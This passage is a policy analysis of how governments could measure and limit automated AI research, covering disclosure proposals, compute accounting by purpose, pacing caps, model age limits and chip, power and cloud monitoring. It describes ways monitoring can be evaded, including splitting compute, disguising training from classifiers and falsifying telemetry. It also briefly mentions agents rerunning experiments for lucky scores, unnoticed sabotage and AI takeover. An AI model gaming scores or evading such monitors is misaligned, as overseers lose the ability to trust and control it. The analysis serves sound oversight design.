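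The choice fits IFP's general criteria for policy in this area, which are that measures should impose little burden if automated research turns out to be harmless and should not create a regulatory apparatus open to misuse. IFP thinks Congress should require companies to explain how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. None of these requirements would clearly reveal the 50,000 experiments, because nothing has gone wrong. IFP supports the AI Incident Reporting Act, which might require a report, but only if "unprompted" is read loosely.

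This leaves a gap in IFP's plan. IFP wants CAISI to develop thresholds for dangerous automated research, and wants the government to consider moving resources towards safety work and wider use of existing AI if a company exceeds one. Officials would need current figures to apply a threshold, but a company close to it would have the strongest reason to stop publishing them.

Companies don't always want to hide automation, though. OpenAI itself announced its automated research intern, since rapid progress can attract customers and investors. Voluntary disclosure may work reasonably well while reporting high levels of automation impresses people, but may fail once it leads to restrictions.

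ARI argues that disclosure must be mandatory and uniform because the evidence comes from internal uses that companies have reasons to keep private. It wants the government to collect evidence on whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or a loop that stalls. It also thinks time is running out to set up a reporting system, because human oversight declines as automation grows.

In September, ARI and more than a dozen other groups repeated the argument in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. They wrote that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but that it would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. ARI followed up in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal's central requirement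 is that major developers would have to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026).

OpenAI has also moved towards supporting mandatory rules. Its requests to Congress include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Independent assessment is the most likely of these to cover research between releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider three frontier AI bills serious, including a revised FRONTIER Act that no longer overrides stronger state laws. Congress could add reporting on automated research to one of these bills.

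### Trade secrets and paperwork

Companies have good reason to keep some of these figures secret. Chan and colleagues rate a breakdown of computing by purpose as highly sensitive because it shows competitors how many chips a company has and how productively it uses them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment. Many frontier companies stopped publishing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

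IFP replies that frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand most of the general technical information it wants published. For figures about a particular company, it argues that the public's need to prepare outweighs commercial concerns. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. IFP's reply is stronger for ratios than for totals, because a competitor learns little from a ratio of 2 without knowing how many chips are involved. But ratios alone can miss growth. If a company doubles its chips and keeps every share the same, it also doubles its experiments, but its ratios don't change.

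ARI would keep the filings confidential and exempt trade secrets from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Companies would publish summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish an annual report combining the companies' data. A regulator would therefore see the increase in experiments, but the public might not.

Industry-wide totals, which Chan and colleagues suggest as one way for governments to protect companies' secrets, can hide large changes at a single company. Suppose the industry has five equal companies and only one increases its experiments. In the first case, experiments would rise from 24% to about 31% of the industry's computing, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary fluctuation. In the second case, they would stay at 24%, and internal inference would rise from 1% to 2.8%.

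OpenAI would let companies redact their public reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, objects that these categories are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The annual audit wouldn't solve this, because it would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, not whether its report was complete. Khan wants the law to specify what a report must contain, when it is due and who receives it. Someone would also have to settle disputes over redactions, and a regulator would keep a confidential, unredacted copy. ARI's scheme already includes a schedule and a confidential recipient, but leaves much of the reports' detailed content to later rules.

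Reporting looks manageable for frontier developers. They already track their computing closely to control costs and plan large runs, so Chan and colleagues think the main work would be sorting it into categories. Software could label each job as it enters the cluster. Companies would need only ordinary accounting to calculate the capital share. Some of the other metrics would be more intrusive to collect, such as those that use software to watch researchers' screens and record how they spend their time.

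ARI limits the burden by covering only a handful of well-resourced developers and protecting those that correct honest mistakes. The scheme would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Checking the reports could be harder than writing them, because few outside organisations are qualified to do it. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors, but Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, which might be quicker to arrange and more independent. ARI also wants the government to do the assessments at first.

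### Deciding what to count

The harder problem is that automated research has no agreed definition. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as recursive self-improvement (RSI), and whether it would count if the agent ran experiments and picked the best results. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, raises this as an objection to proposals to ban RSI. A ban needs a clear definition because it determines what is illegal, but a reporting rule can use a rougher one as long as all companies use the same definition and keep it from quarter to quarter.

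Even so, the figures depend heavily on definitions. If a person tells an agent to find the best data mix and the agent plans 1,000 runs, a company could call those runs AI-designed or say that a person designed the project. At Anthropic in August, the ratio of AI-designed to human-designed work would have been about 0.35 if only the 26% of work that Claude led counted as AI-designed, but more than 9 if everything Claude collaborated on counted. These figures measure work, not compute, but IFP's ratio would have the same problem.

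OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards RSI. It wants CAISI to urgently develop measures with companies, academics and national security agencies, and says that its blueprint offers guiding principles and that the details should come later. Khan replies that a duty to monitor something can't bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. Companies would also help design the measure and supply its data, which would give them a lot of influence over what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

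ARI and GovAI partly avoid this difficulty because they ask for things a company can count now, such as chips in use and outputs reviewed. ARI treats companies' own estimates, such as the hours of human research that agents replace, only as supplements. Under ARI's proposal, the law would set broad categories, and regulators would write the measurement rules, which they could update as research methods changed.

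But writing those rules could take years. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported. ARI's material-change filing could face the same delay. ARI's quarterly figures depend less on defining a trigger, so regulators could start with those.

Chan and colleagues warn that companies might also understate their automation on purpose because they fear government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations collect or check some of the data. Under ARI's proposal, companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements but not for a truthful disclosure alone. An accurate report could still hurt a company, because it could lead to stricter reporting duties or show that the company had crossed a limit in its own safety framework and must now respond.

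### More experiments without more progress

A company could run ten times as many experiments and learn very little more. A reporting system would count even the reruns that some agents in the controlled tests used to get a lucky score. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI might automate nearly every research task while progress still depended on one that only people could do, such as setting the overall direction. The metrics would then show a lot of automation even though progress had not sped up. If AI later took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

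One proposal is to read several metrics together. One metric tracks how much less compute a company needs each year to reach a fixed score on a test. If the number of experiments rose tenfold and this trend did not improve, a regulator would have some reason to think most of the experiments had achieved little.

It would be risky to conclude this after a single quarter, because gains that grow with scale might not fully appear until the company's next large training run, which in this example hasn't started. Chan and colleagues also note that better efficiency can come from better data or larger training runs, so it would be hard to credit the agents even if the trend did improve.

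The figures would still be useful for judging oversight. If the agents produce ten times as many results and people check the same number as before, more errors or sabotage could go unnoticed. This is a good reason to report review rates even if nobody yet knows how much automation speeds up progress.

Toner and colleagues doubt that better data would settle the larger argument about acceleration. Experts who expect research to speed up and experts who expect it to level off make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same increase in opposite ways. Toner and colleagues still want the data because the existing evidence is too limited to measure or forecast automation. Under ARI's scheme, a regulator who couldn't interpret a company's filing could send examiners to look at its internal records and find out what the 50,000 experiments were for.

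## Accounting for all of a company's computing by purpose

A company that reports only chosen figures, such as how many of its agents' results people review, leaves most of its computing unreported. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies instead log every GPU-hour and its purpose, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. The scheme needs no FLOP threshold because it counts every job, however small. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and wants companies to slow it down.

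### From log entries to published shares

The company starts with a database of every job its chips run. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, chip type and time. The other details depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets; the agent that started the job; any jobs and agents the job started |
| Serving customers | Account, model and number of tokens; whether the output feeds into training; the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep it |
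| Internal inference | Account, model and number of tokens; the transcript, with the same exception; any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model and number of tokens; the jobs it watches; the transcript, with a similar exception |

The links between agents and jobs are the most useful part for automated research. If an agent starts 1,000 training runs overnight, each run's entry links back to that agent, so the company could add up the GPU-hours of all the runs that agents started. To show how much computing agents allocate on their own, the log would also need a field for whether a person approved each run.

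Next, the company converts the hours on its different chips to one unit, such as H100-hours. The conversion can change each purpose's share a lot. Suppose a company does research on 50,000 GB300s and serves customers with 50,000 H100s. Research takes half of the chip-hours, but a GB300 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so research takes 69% of the computing measured by peak speed. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the conversion ratios they use.

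AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work, which makes models more capable, and everything else. Capabilities work includes running experiments on algorithms and data, generating training data, training better models, and running any internal inference that supports these. The company also estimates how much of its computing was idle because chips were spares, out of service or not yet in use. A research chip that waits between experiments presumably counts as idle too. A company whose research chips often wait would therefore report a smaller share of its computing as research than the share it pays for.

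Finally, the company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The report would also explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen would start by making the report part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move it as soon as possible to financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

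### Twenty thousand runs in one line

Dean and Larsen illustrate the scheme with an invented company, before and after it moves computing away from capabilities research.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
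| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, so the company's full capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%.

Suppose the company has 100,000 H100s and runs the 20,000 small experiments from the earlier example over a year. In two weeks, its chips supply 33.6 million GPU-hours. About 770 of the experiments run in that time at 8,000 GPU-hours each, using 6.2 million GPU-hours, or 18% of the total. A single experiment uses about 0.02%, far too little to notice, but together they make up more than a quarter of the 64% line.

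This is a big improvement, because the other laws and proposals could miss these experiments entirely. But the line also includes final training runs, synthetic data and the agents' own computing. If the company finished a large training run and used the freed chips to double its experiments, the line would still be 64%. Dean and Larsen define internal inference as a separate category, but their example doesn't give it its own line. A regulator interested in automation should ask for two more lines, one for internal inference and one for runs that agents started. The company could produce both from the same log.

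A rule that limits the total needs only a single line. In the "after" column, the 20,000 experiments would use nearly all of the capabilities allowance, leaving almost nothing for a final training run or for agents.

### How far auditors could trust the account

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to establish both that the computing they can see matches the published shares and that the company has no computing they can't see. The second check is needed because even a perfect log of 90% of the company's chips wouldn't show how it uses the other 10%.

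Executives might lie about how their company uses its computing, or employees might hide work from them. Dean and Larsen also worry that companies might, without lying, shift work towards favourable categories or out of the company. They expect legal liability to help, since a chief executive who has to sign the figures will want someone inside the company to check them first.

Honest companies would also have trouble accounting for their computing by purpose. CSET points out that the industry has no common standard for measuring and recording computing use, and that even the divisions of one large company may not share one. An auditor would have to reconcile their different methods before comparing one company with another.

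Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a strict limit would have strong reasons to get around it. With additional auditing measures, they argue, the error could stay at about 6% even under that pressure. They based this estimate on reasoning about which evasions the extra measures would catch, not on real audits. They also published the proposal quickly, without much confidence in any one detail.

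If 6% means six percentage points of the company's total computing, that is enough to run about 6,600 of the 20,000 experiments at the company with 100,000 chips. That amount hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether research takes 20% or 60% of the computing, but under a 15% limit, research's true share could be 21%.

### Minimum shares and their effect on the pace

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules that would depend on such accounts. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave 5% for capabilities research, including experiments, final training runs and research agents.

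This would be a drastic change. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from Anthropic's figures that paying customers account for at most 27–38% of its compute spending. The AI Futures Project would also have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, to stop them from indirectly using the compute that serves customers for research.

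The group modelled the rules as starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. It assumed that some findings from the safety research would also improve capabilities, with the same effect as another 5% of computing. Gan's economic model starts at the same milestone and gives a sense of how much time such rules could buy. Without any limits, AI surpasses the best human experts 18 months later. Computing doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing it gets:

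Months to completion = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √(new share ÷ old share))

Gan assumes that capabilities research starts with 50% of the computing and finds that halving this share delays completion by only 4.1 months. The table applies the formula to deeper cuts.

| Capabilities share | Months to completion | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | none |
| 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 25.4 | 7.4 |
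| 10% | 28.2 | 10.2 |
| 5% | 33.1 | 15.1 |

Cutting the computing used for capabilities research by nine tenths less than doubles the time needed, because research has square-root returns to computing and a slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. If safety research contributes as much to capabilities as another 5% of the company's computing would, as the AI Futures Project assumed, the effective share for capabilities is 10% and the delay falls from about 15 months to 10. Undetected capabilities work using six percentage points of the company's computing would shorten the delay by a similar amount.

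These results depend on how much research slows when it loses chips, which nobody has measured well. The loss from halving the share would be 5.4 months if the pace of research were proportional to computing, and 2.9 months if it were proportional to computing raised to the power 0.3.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That is longer than the 7.4 months in the table. Part of the difference may be that their example company starts with 66% of its computing on capabilities, a share for which Gan's formula gives 9.3 months. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put something more durable in place.

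A fixed percentage also slows research at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project concedes that most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak, and it would prefer to go slowly near the end, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety. A percentage cap also grows with the company's computing. If that doubles every six months, a 15% share allows four times as many experiments after a year. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay from June 2026, recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute as part of a layered set of restrictions. If the cap were a fixed amount, it would not rise as companies bought chips, although better algorithms would still let them learn more from each GPU-hour.

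### Limiting which models may assist research

A regulator could instead restrict the agents that run the experiments. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), favours a milder version. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model may help to improve its successors. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait.

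Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would continue with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse.

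If efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months inside companies, as it did in Jaffe and Sherburn's controlled tests, an agent 60 days behind needs about 1.6 times as much computing to reach the same result, and one nine months behind needs eight times as much. The nine-month rule could therefore slow a loop considerably even if the number of experiments stayed the same.

Age limits would still require a complete account. Lifland points out that an auditor has to check that no internal job uses a forbidden model, that outside customers aren't doing the research on the company's behalf, and that no chips are missing from the log. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on computing to be about as good as age limits or slightly better. Ideally, they would use both, because a cap slows research at once and an age limit has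 more effect later.

In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project preferred a different long-run system, in which outside assessors estimate the risk a company is running and the government sets a maximum. That would allow fast progress where a company can show it is safe. By November the group's blog carried a more sceptical view of a related approach, in which companies must convince auditors that each model is safe. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while under pressure to approve. A percentage of GPU-hours is a cruder measure, but people can agree on what it means.

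### Separating safety research from capabilities research

They can agree as long as they can tell the two kinds of research apart. Suppose a team trains an agent to stop cheating on programming tasks. The agent becomes safer, but also better at programming, because it now has to solve the problem. Most people would call this safety research, but a company interested only in sales might run the same experiments.

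Dean and Larsen would count the work as capabilities research, because their category includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that they can't define the category precisely, but say the exact definition doesn't matter much as long as a company can't use its remaining research computing to improve capabilities significantly. Anthropic's definition is less strict about mixed projects, though it still treats work that helps capabilities and safety equally as capabilities research.

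Under the strict definition, a project that improves safety a lot and capabilities a little would compete for GPU-hours with projects that only improve capabilities. If the cap is tight, a company might drop the safety project.

To discourage false labels, the published report would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, which the company would pick at random in proportion to the computing they use. If a tenth of that computing went to mislabelled projects, the chance of at least one appearing in the sample would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. The sample is therefore good at exposing a large deception, assuming that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is often hard with mixed projects.

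The AI Futures Project tries to avoid having to separate safety research from capabilities research. Under its 25% minimum for safety computing, companies would have to publish the code and results from that computing, with limited exceptions. A company that used it for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the findings with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do this. An auditor would mainly check that the company had published everything, which is much easier than judging what the research was for.

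Compulsory publication could make the safety research worse, though. Much of the most relevant work involves a company's newest models and production code, which it won't want to reveal. Researchers might switch to older code and study problems that no longer matter. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes approving some exceptions in advance, for instance for code that reveals a model's architecture, and letting researchers ask auditors for more. Auditors would see the full records and make sure any capabilities findings were still published.

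Publishing a finding also changes who benefits from it without making it less powerful. If a safety project finds a way to train models 1.2 times as efficiently and the company publishes it, the company gains no lead, but its competitors, including those abroad, can train better models too. This could be worse than keeping the finding secret if the rule is meant to slow the whole industry.

The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5% for safety research, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively used all of it on capabilities. It would raise the minimum towards 25% only once the arrangement was producing useful safety work. This is sensible, because the harm from a mistake depends on how much safety and capabilities research overlap. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research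 also advances capabilities.

### The case against slowing research

Many people who acknowledge the risks still oppose a halt. Amodei wants a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht sees more promise in pacing but objects that it has no agreed definition and that the many proposed mechanisms are flawed.

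Competition with China is the most common reason given for going faster. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms and would slow down too if they no longer could. The group also argues that racing ahead is less useful while American companies can't protect their models from theft.

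Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow down without falling behind China because it has about nine times as much AI computing. This is a good argument for a moderate cap but a weaker one for the 5% share. If China's total computing is 1 and we suppose it devotes 64% to capabilities research, it uses 0.64. American companies would still use 1.35 under a 15% cap, about twice China's amount, but only 0.45 under a 5% cap, which would put them behind. Parrack also considers how the American advantage might fail, for instance if export controls break down or if China pools its chips and the United States can't.

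A slowdown could also end badly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises an AI Futures Project plan in which an international deal would pause software progress while countries build up huge amounts of computing. If the deal collapsed, those chips could drive a much faster acceleration than the one it had prevented. Minimum shares carry a smaller version of this risk. In August, OpenAI moved many of its chips between models within a week, so a company might move computing from customers back to research almost as quickly.

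Lifland raises the opposite problem with rules that delay only large training runs. Small experiments would continue, and companies would accumulate better algorithms they could apply all at once when the next run began. Rivals could steal the unused improvements in the meantime. Lifland therefore wants any slowdown to cover the experiments too.

Safety work may require less sacrifice if its computing comes from customers instead of capabilities research. Gan's baseline starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from an AI Futures Project example. If customers give up some of their computing and most of the extra safety work is done early, the chance falls to 51% without delaying any capability. Letting the regulator cut capabilities research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

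The answer changes when research already takes more than about 64% of the computing, because a cut then causes less delay. Dean and Larsen's example company is right at that point, and Gan thinks Anthropic is probably past it. These results come from a model with assumed risks, but they give regulators a practical reason to want the accounts before choosing a rule, since whether a cut is worthwhile could depend on how a company divides its chips.

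## Checking computing use through chips, data centres and cloud providers

Even an audited account of a company's computing is based on the company's own logs. An outsider who doesn't trust those logs needs other evidence, such as the number of chips the company has, the power they draw, its cloud bills or its network traffic. Researchers have mostly designed such checks to find large training runs, and small experiments are harder to detect.

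In a large run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks. They alternate between computing and exchanging results, often about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls regularly and huge amounts of data move between machines. A small experiment may last minutes or days. Hugging Face's usual test ran on eight chips, which fit in one machine and don't need to exchange data with other machines. If the 20,000 experiments in the earlier example each used 64 H100s, each would take about five days and occupy 0.4% of the company's 18,000 chips. Some experimental work, such as generating synthetic text or testing a finished model, is inference and looks much like answering customers' questions.

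### Registers of chips and data centres

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity and record where it goes after it leaves the factory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates registers as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Registration is easier because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. Software could also check where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places, since no signal travels faster than light.

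Like the cluster reports under Executive Order 14110, a register would show the most computing a company could use for experiments, but not the experiments themselves. For 18,000 H100s, that maximum is 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year at peak speed.

Every operation uses energy, but a power reading alone can't show how many operations a chip performed. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter can measure. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power reading might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a simpler number format than the one the operator declares, and chips run faster in simpler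 formats. One schedule the researchers tested hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With much more information, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059 of capacity.

If the same fractions applied to 18,000 H100s, the chips would perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 0.41, which is more than the 20,000 experiments need. At 0.059, they could still run about 3,300 of them. Power readings alone are therefore a poor guide to how much research a company does.

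A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would count operations directly. H100 chips already have suitable counters, but these were built for debugging, and a chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

### Cloud providers' records

Cloud providers already know how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what network connections, because they need this information for billing and maintenance. Ansari considers these records usable now. They would be most informative about a customer who rents chips separately for each experiment, but a company that rents 18,000 chips for a year and schedules its own jobs would probably appear as one customer with 158 million chip-hours.

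Cloud providers' records don't cover chips that a company owns, and each provider sees only its own customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposed that providers act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, warned that they would find it hard to combine their data. It argued that this matters less for frontier runs, because a developer would have to split one among more than ten providers with enough capacity to keep each share below the threshold. This obstacle doesn't apply to small experiments, which almost any provider can host.

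Stricter identity checks would help link accounts held by the same company. Ansari rates such checks as a near-term measure and thinks coordination between providers would be the difficult part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that jobs from apparently separate customers may all belong to one actor.

### Detecting computation split into pieces

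Splitting or altering jobs to avoid regulation is called compute structuring, after the practice of dividing bank payments to stay under reporting limits. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud providers to detect it.

The provider first classifies each job. If the customer says a job is training, the provider accepts that. For any other job, it compares three figures with thresholds: the total operations the chips could have performed, the operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potentially training. If the legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for a single job, so that the provider can still detect the pieces of a large run.

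The provider then adds up the operations in all jobs that could be training. It combines jobs that ran one after another, since each could have continued training the same model, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. The customer is flagged for inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the average speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,100 H100s.

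The method relies on five assumptions:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training
- they can measure each job without looking at code or data
- they know who their customers are
- they may share information about large jobs with each other or a regulator
- a developer wants to finish a new model within about 18 months

Seferis and Fist say that providers already collect most of the data, but that arrangements for sharing it are only partly in place. They haven't tested their argument on real jobs. Their strongest point is that disguising a job can only add activity, so a job that needs a lot of computing will still exceed the thresholds. The one failure case they identify is training in which the separate pieces hardly need to communicate, which they considered unproven at frontier scale.

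In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation based on published training methods and found that developers could exceed several legal thresholds within two years using many small sites with ordinary internet connections. Each site would be too small to find from its heat or electricity use, so inspectors would have to rely on network monitoring and visits. Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining financial records, protecting whistleblowers and requiring registration of clusters with large memory as well as those with high computing power. The results extrapolate from smaller training runs, so the exact limits are uncertain.

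Small experiments are a different problem because they don't need to be parts of one model. Hugging Face's usual test falls below all three of Seferis and Fist's job thresholds, so a provider would count it as training only if the customer said so. Even if the provider knew that all 20,000 experiments were training, the method wouldn't add them together. At 64 chips each, about 280 would run at a time, and about 70 could run one after another in a year. Those 70 would total 2 × 10²⁴ possible operations, a fiftieth of 10²⁶. Experiments running side by side exchange almost no data, even if an agent uses their scores to choose the next batch.

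Time limits don't help with experiments either, because an experiment takes days and its result is useful immediately. Forcing a hidden frontier run to take three years makes sense because the model will be outdated by the time it is finished.

### Telling training from other work

A regulator could also monitor chips to see what kind of work they are doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and built a classifier that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. The runs averaged only about five GPU-minutes, so even a short, small experiment can be recognised if someone is monitoring the right chip.

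Accuracy averaged 95.2% for disguises that were new to the classifier. It fell to 43–87% for the hardest ones, which the researchers designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier also misclassified other work as training 3.06% of the time, so a single check of 10,000 chips serving customers would wrongly flag about 300 of them. If the operator is the one being monitored, its software could falsify the readings, so the method needs new hardware to protect them.

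An external probe avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded it for five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen. They tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, though an extra rule raised this to at least 98%.

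Inspectors can also record what permitted work looks like and raise an alarm when a chip does anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 declared to be idle or running inference. The monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes, which lasted five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise over 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one event is a poor basis for estimating a rate. The monitor also needs a clean recording of the permitted work. If training was running during that recording, the monitor can miss training without any warning.

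This kind of monitoring suits a data centre that should only be serving customers. It is less useful in a research cluster, where thousands of different experiments are permitted and almost any signal could come from one of them.

One power meter for the whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip, but worse at finding experiments. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the rhythm of a large run even when its speed drifts. On simulated data, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It still detected 87% of runs within a day under the best disguise the researchers found, which nearly doubled the computing needed to train a small test model. The method treated the simulated building's eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs as background. It still worked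 when the main run's share of the power used for AI fell to 20%, but a 64-chip experiment among 18,000 chips would account for only about 0.4%.

None of these signals shows why a chip is training a model. A company might be testing an idea, fine-tuning a model for a customer or preparing its next release. Most of the chips in a reinforcement-learning run may be generating attempts, as at Reflection AI, so a classifier might well label the run as inference. These methods are better at confirming that a chip is not training than at measuring how much research a company does.

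### Network taps and re-running jobs

To learn what a job was for, inspectors need evidence of its code, data or results. Network taps could provide this evidence without the information leaving the company. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a complete system for two rival states.

A tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and can't be used to recover them. The inspectors store the hashes and the company keeps the original data, so the company can't substitute different data without being caught. The inspectors then choose hashes at random, and the company has to load the matching data into a sealed computer system in its own building. Both sides' equipment re-runs the job and checks whether the results match, and only the agreed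 finding leaves the building.

The draft argues that inspectors need evidence about every job because totals, such as the share of computing used for training, aren't enough to enforce detailed rules. For automated research, the sampled data could include the agent's instructions, the training code and the score. Inspectors could then tell an experiment from customer work and perhaps see whether an agent had started the experiment.

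Suppose the inspectors sample jobs in proportion to their GPU-hours. If 1% of the computing went to undeclared experiments, 300 samples would give them a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. They would need about 15,000 samples to have the same chance of finding one particular experiment that used 0.02% of the computing.

One advantage of small jobs for inspectors is that each takes little computing to repeat. Re-running 300 of the 20,000 experiments in full would take only 1.5% of the computing that all of them used, and inspectors could reduce this further by repeating only parts of each job. They would have to allow for small numerical differences between chips, or control the calculations closely enough to avoid them.

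Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a tap whose hashes both sides can check (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but it still has to be built. The draft system could in principle use parts available today. It would also need guards, inspections and protection against hidden connections, because the tap can't account for data sent through a cable it isn't attached to.

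Security features in the chips could eventually do some of this checking. Ansari reports that H100s can already run a job in a protected area and certify facts about it, but can't yet do so for jobs on several GPUs. The method could therefore suit a one-chip experiment better than a frontier run. A certificate might show that one experiment happened as described, but it wouldn't show that the company ran no others.

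### Research too small to detect

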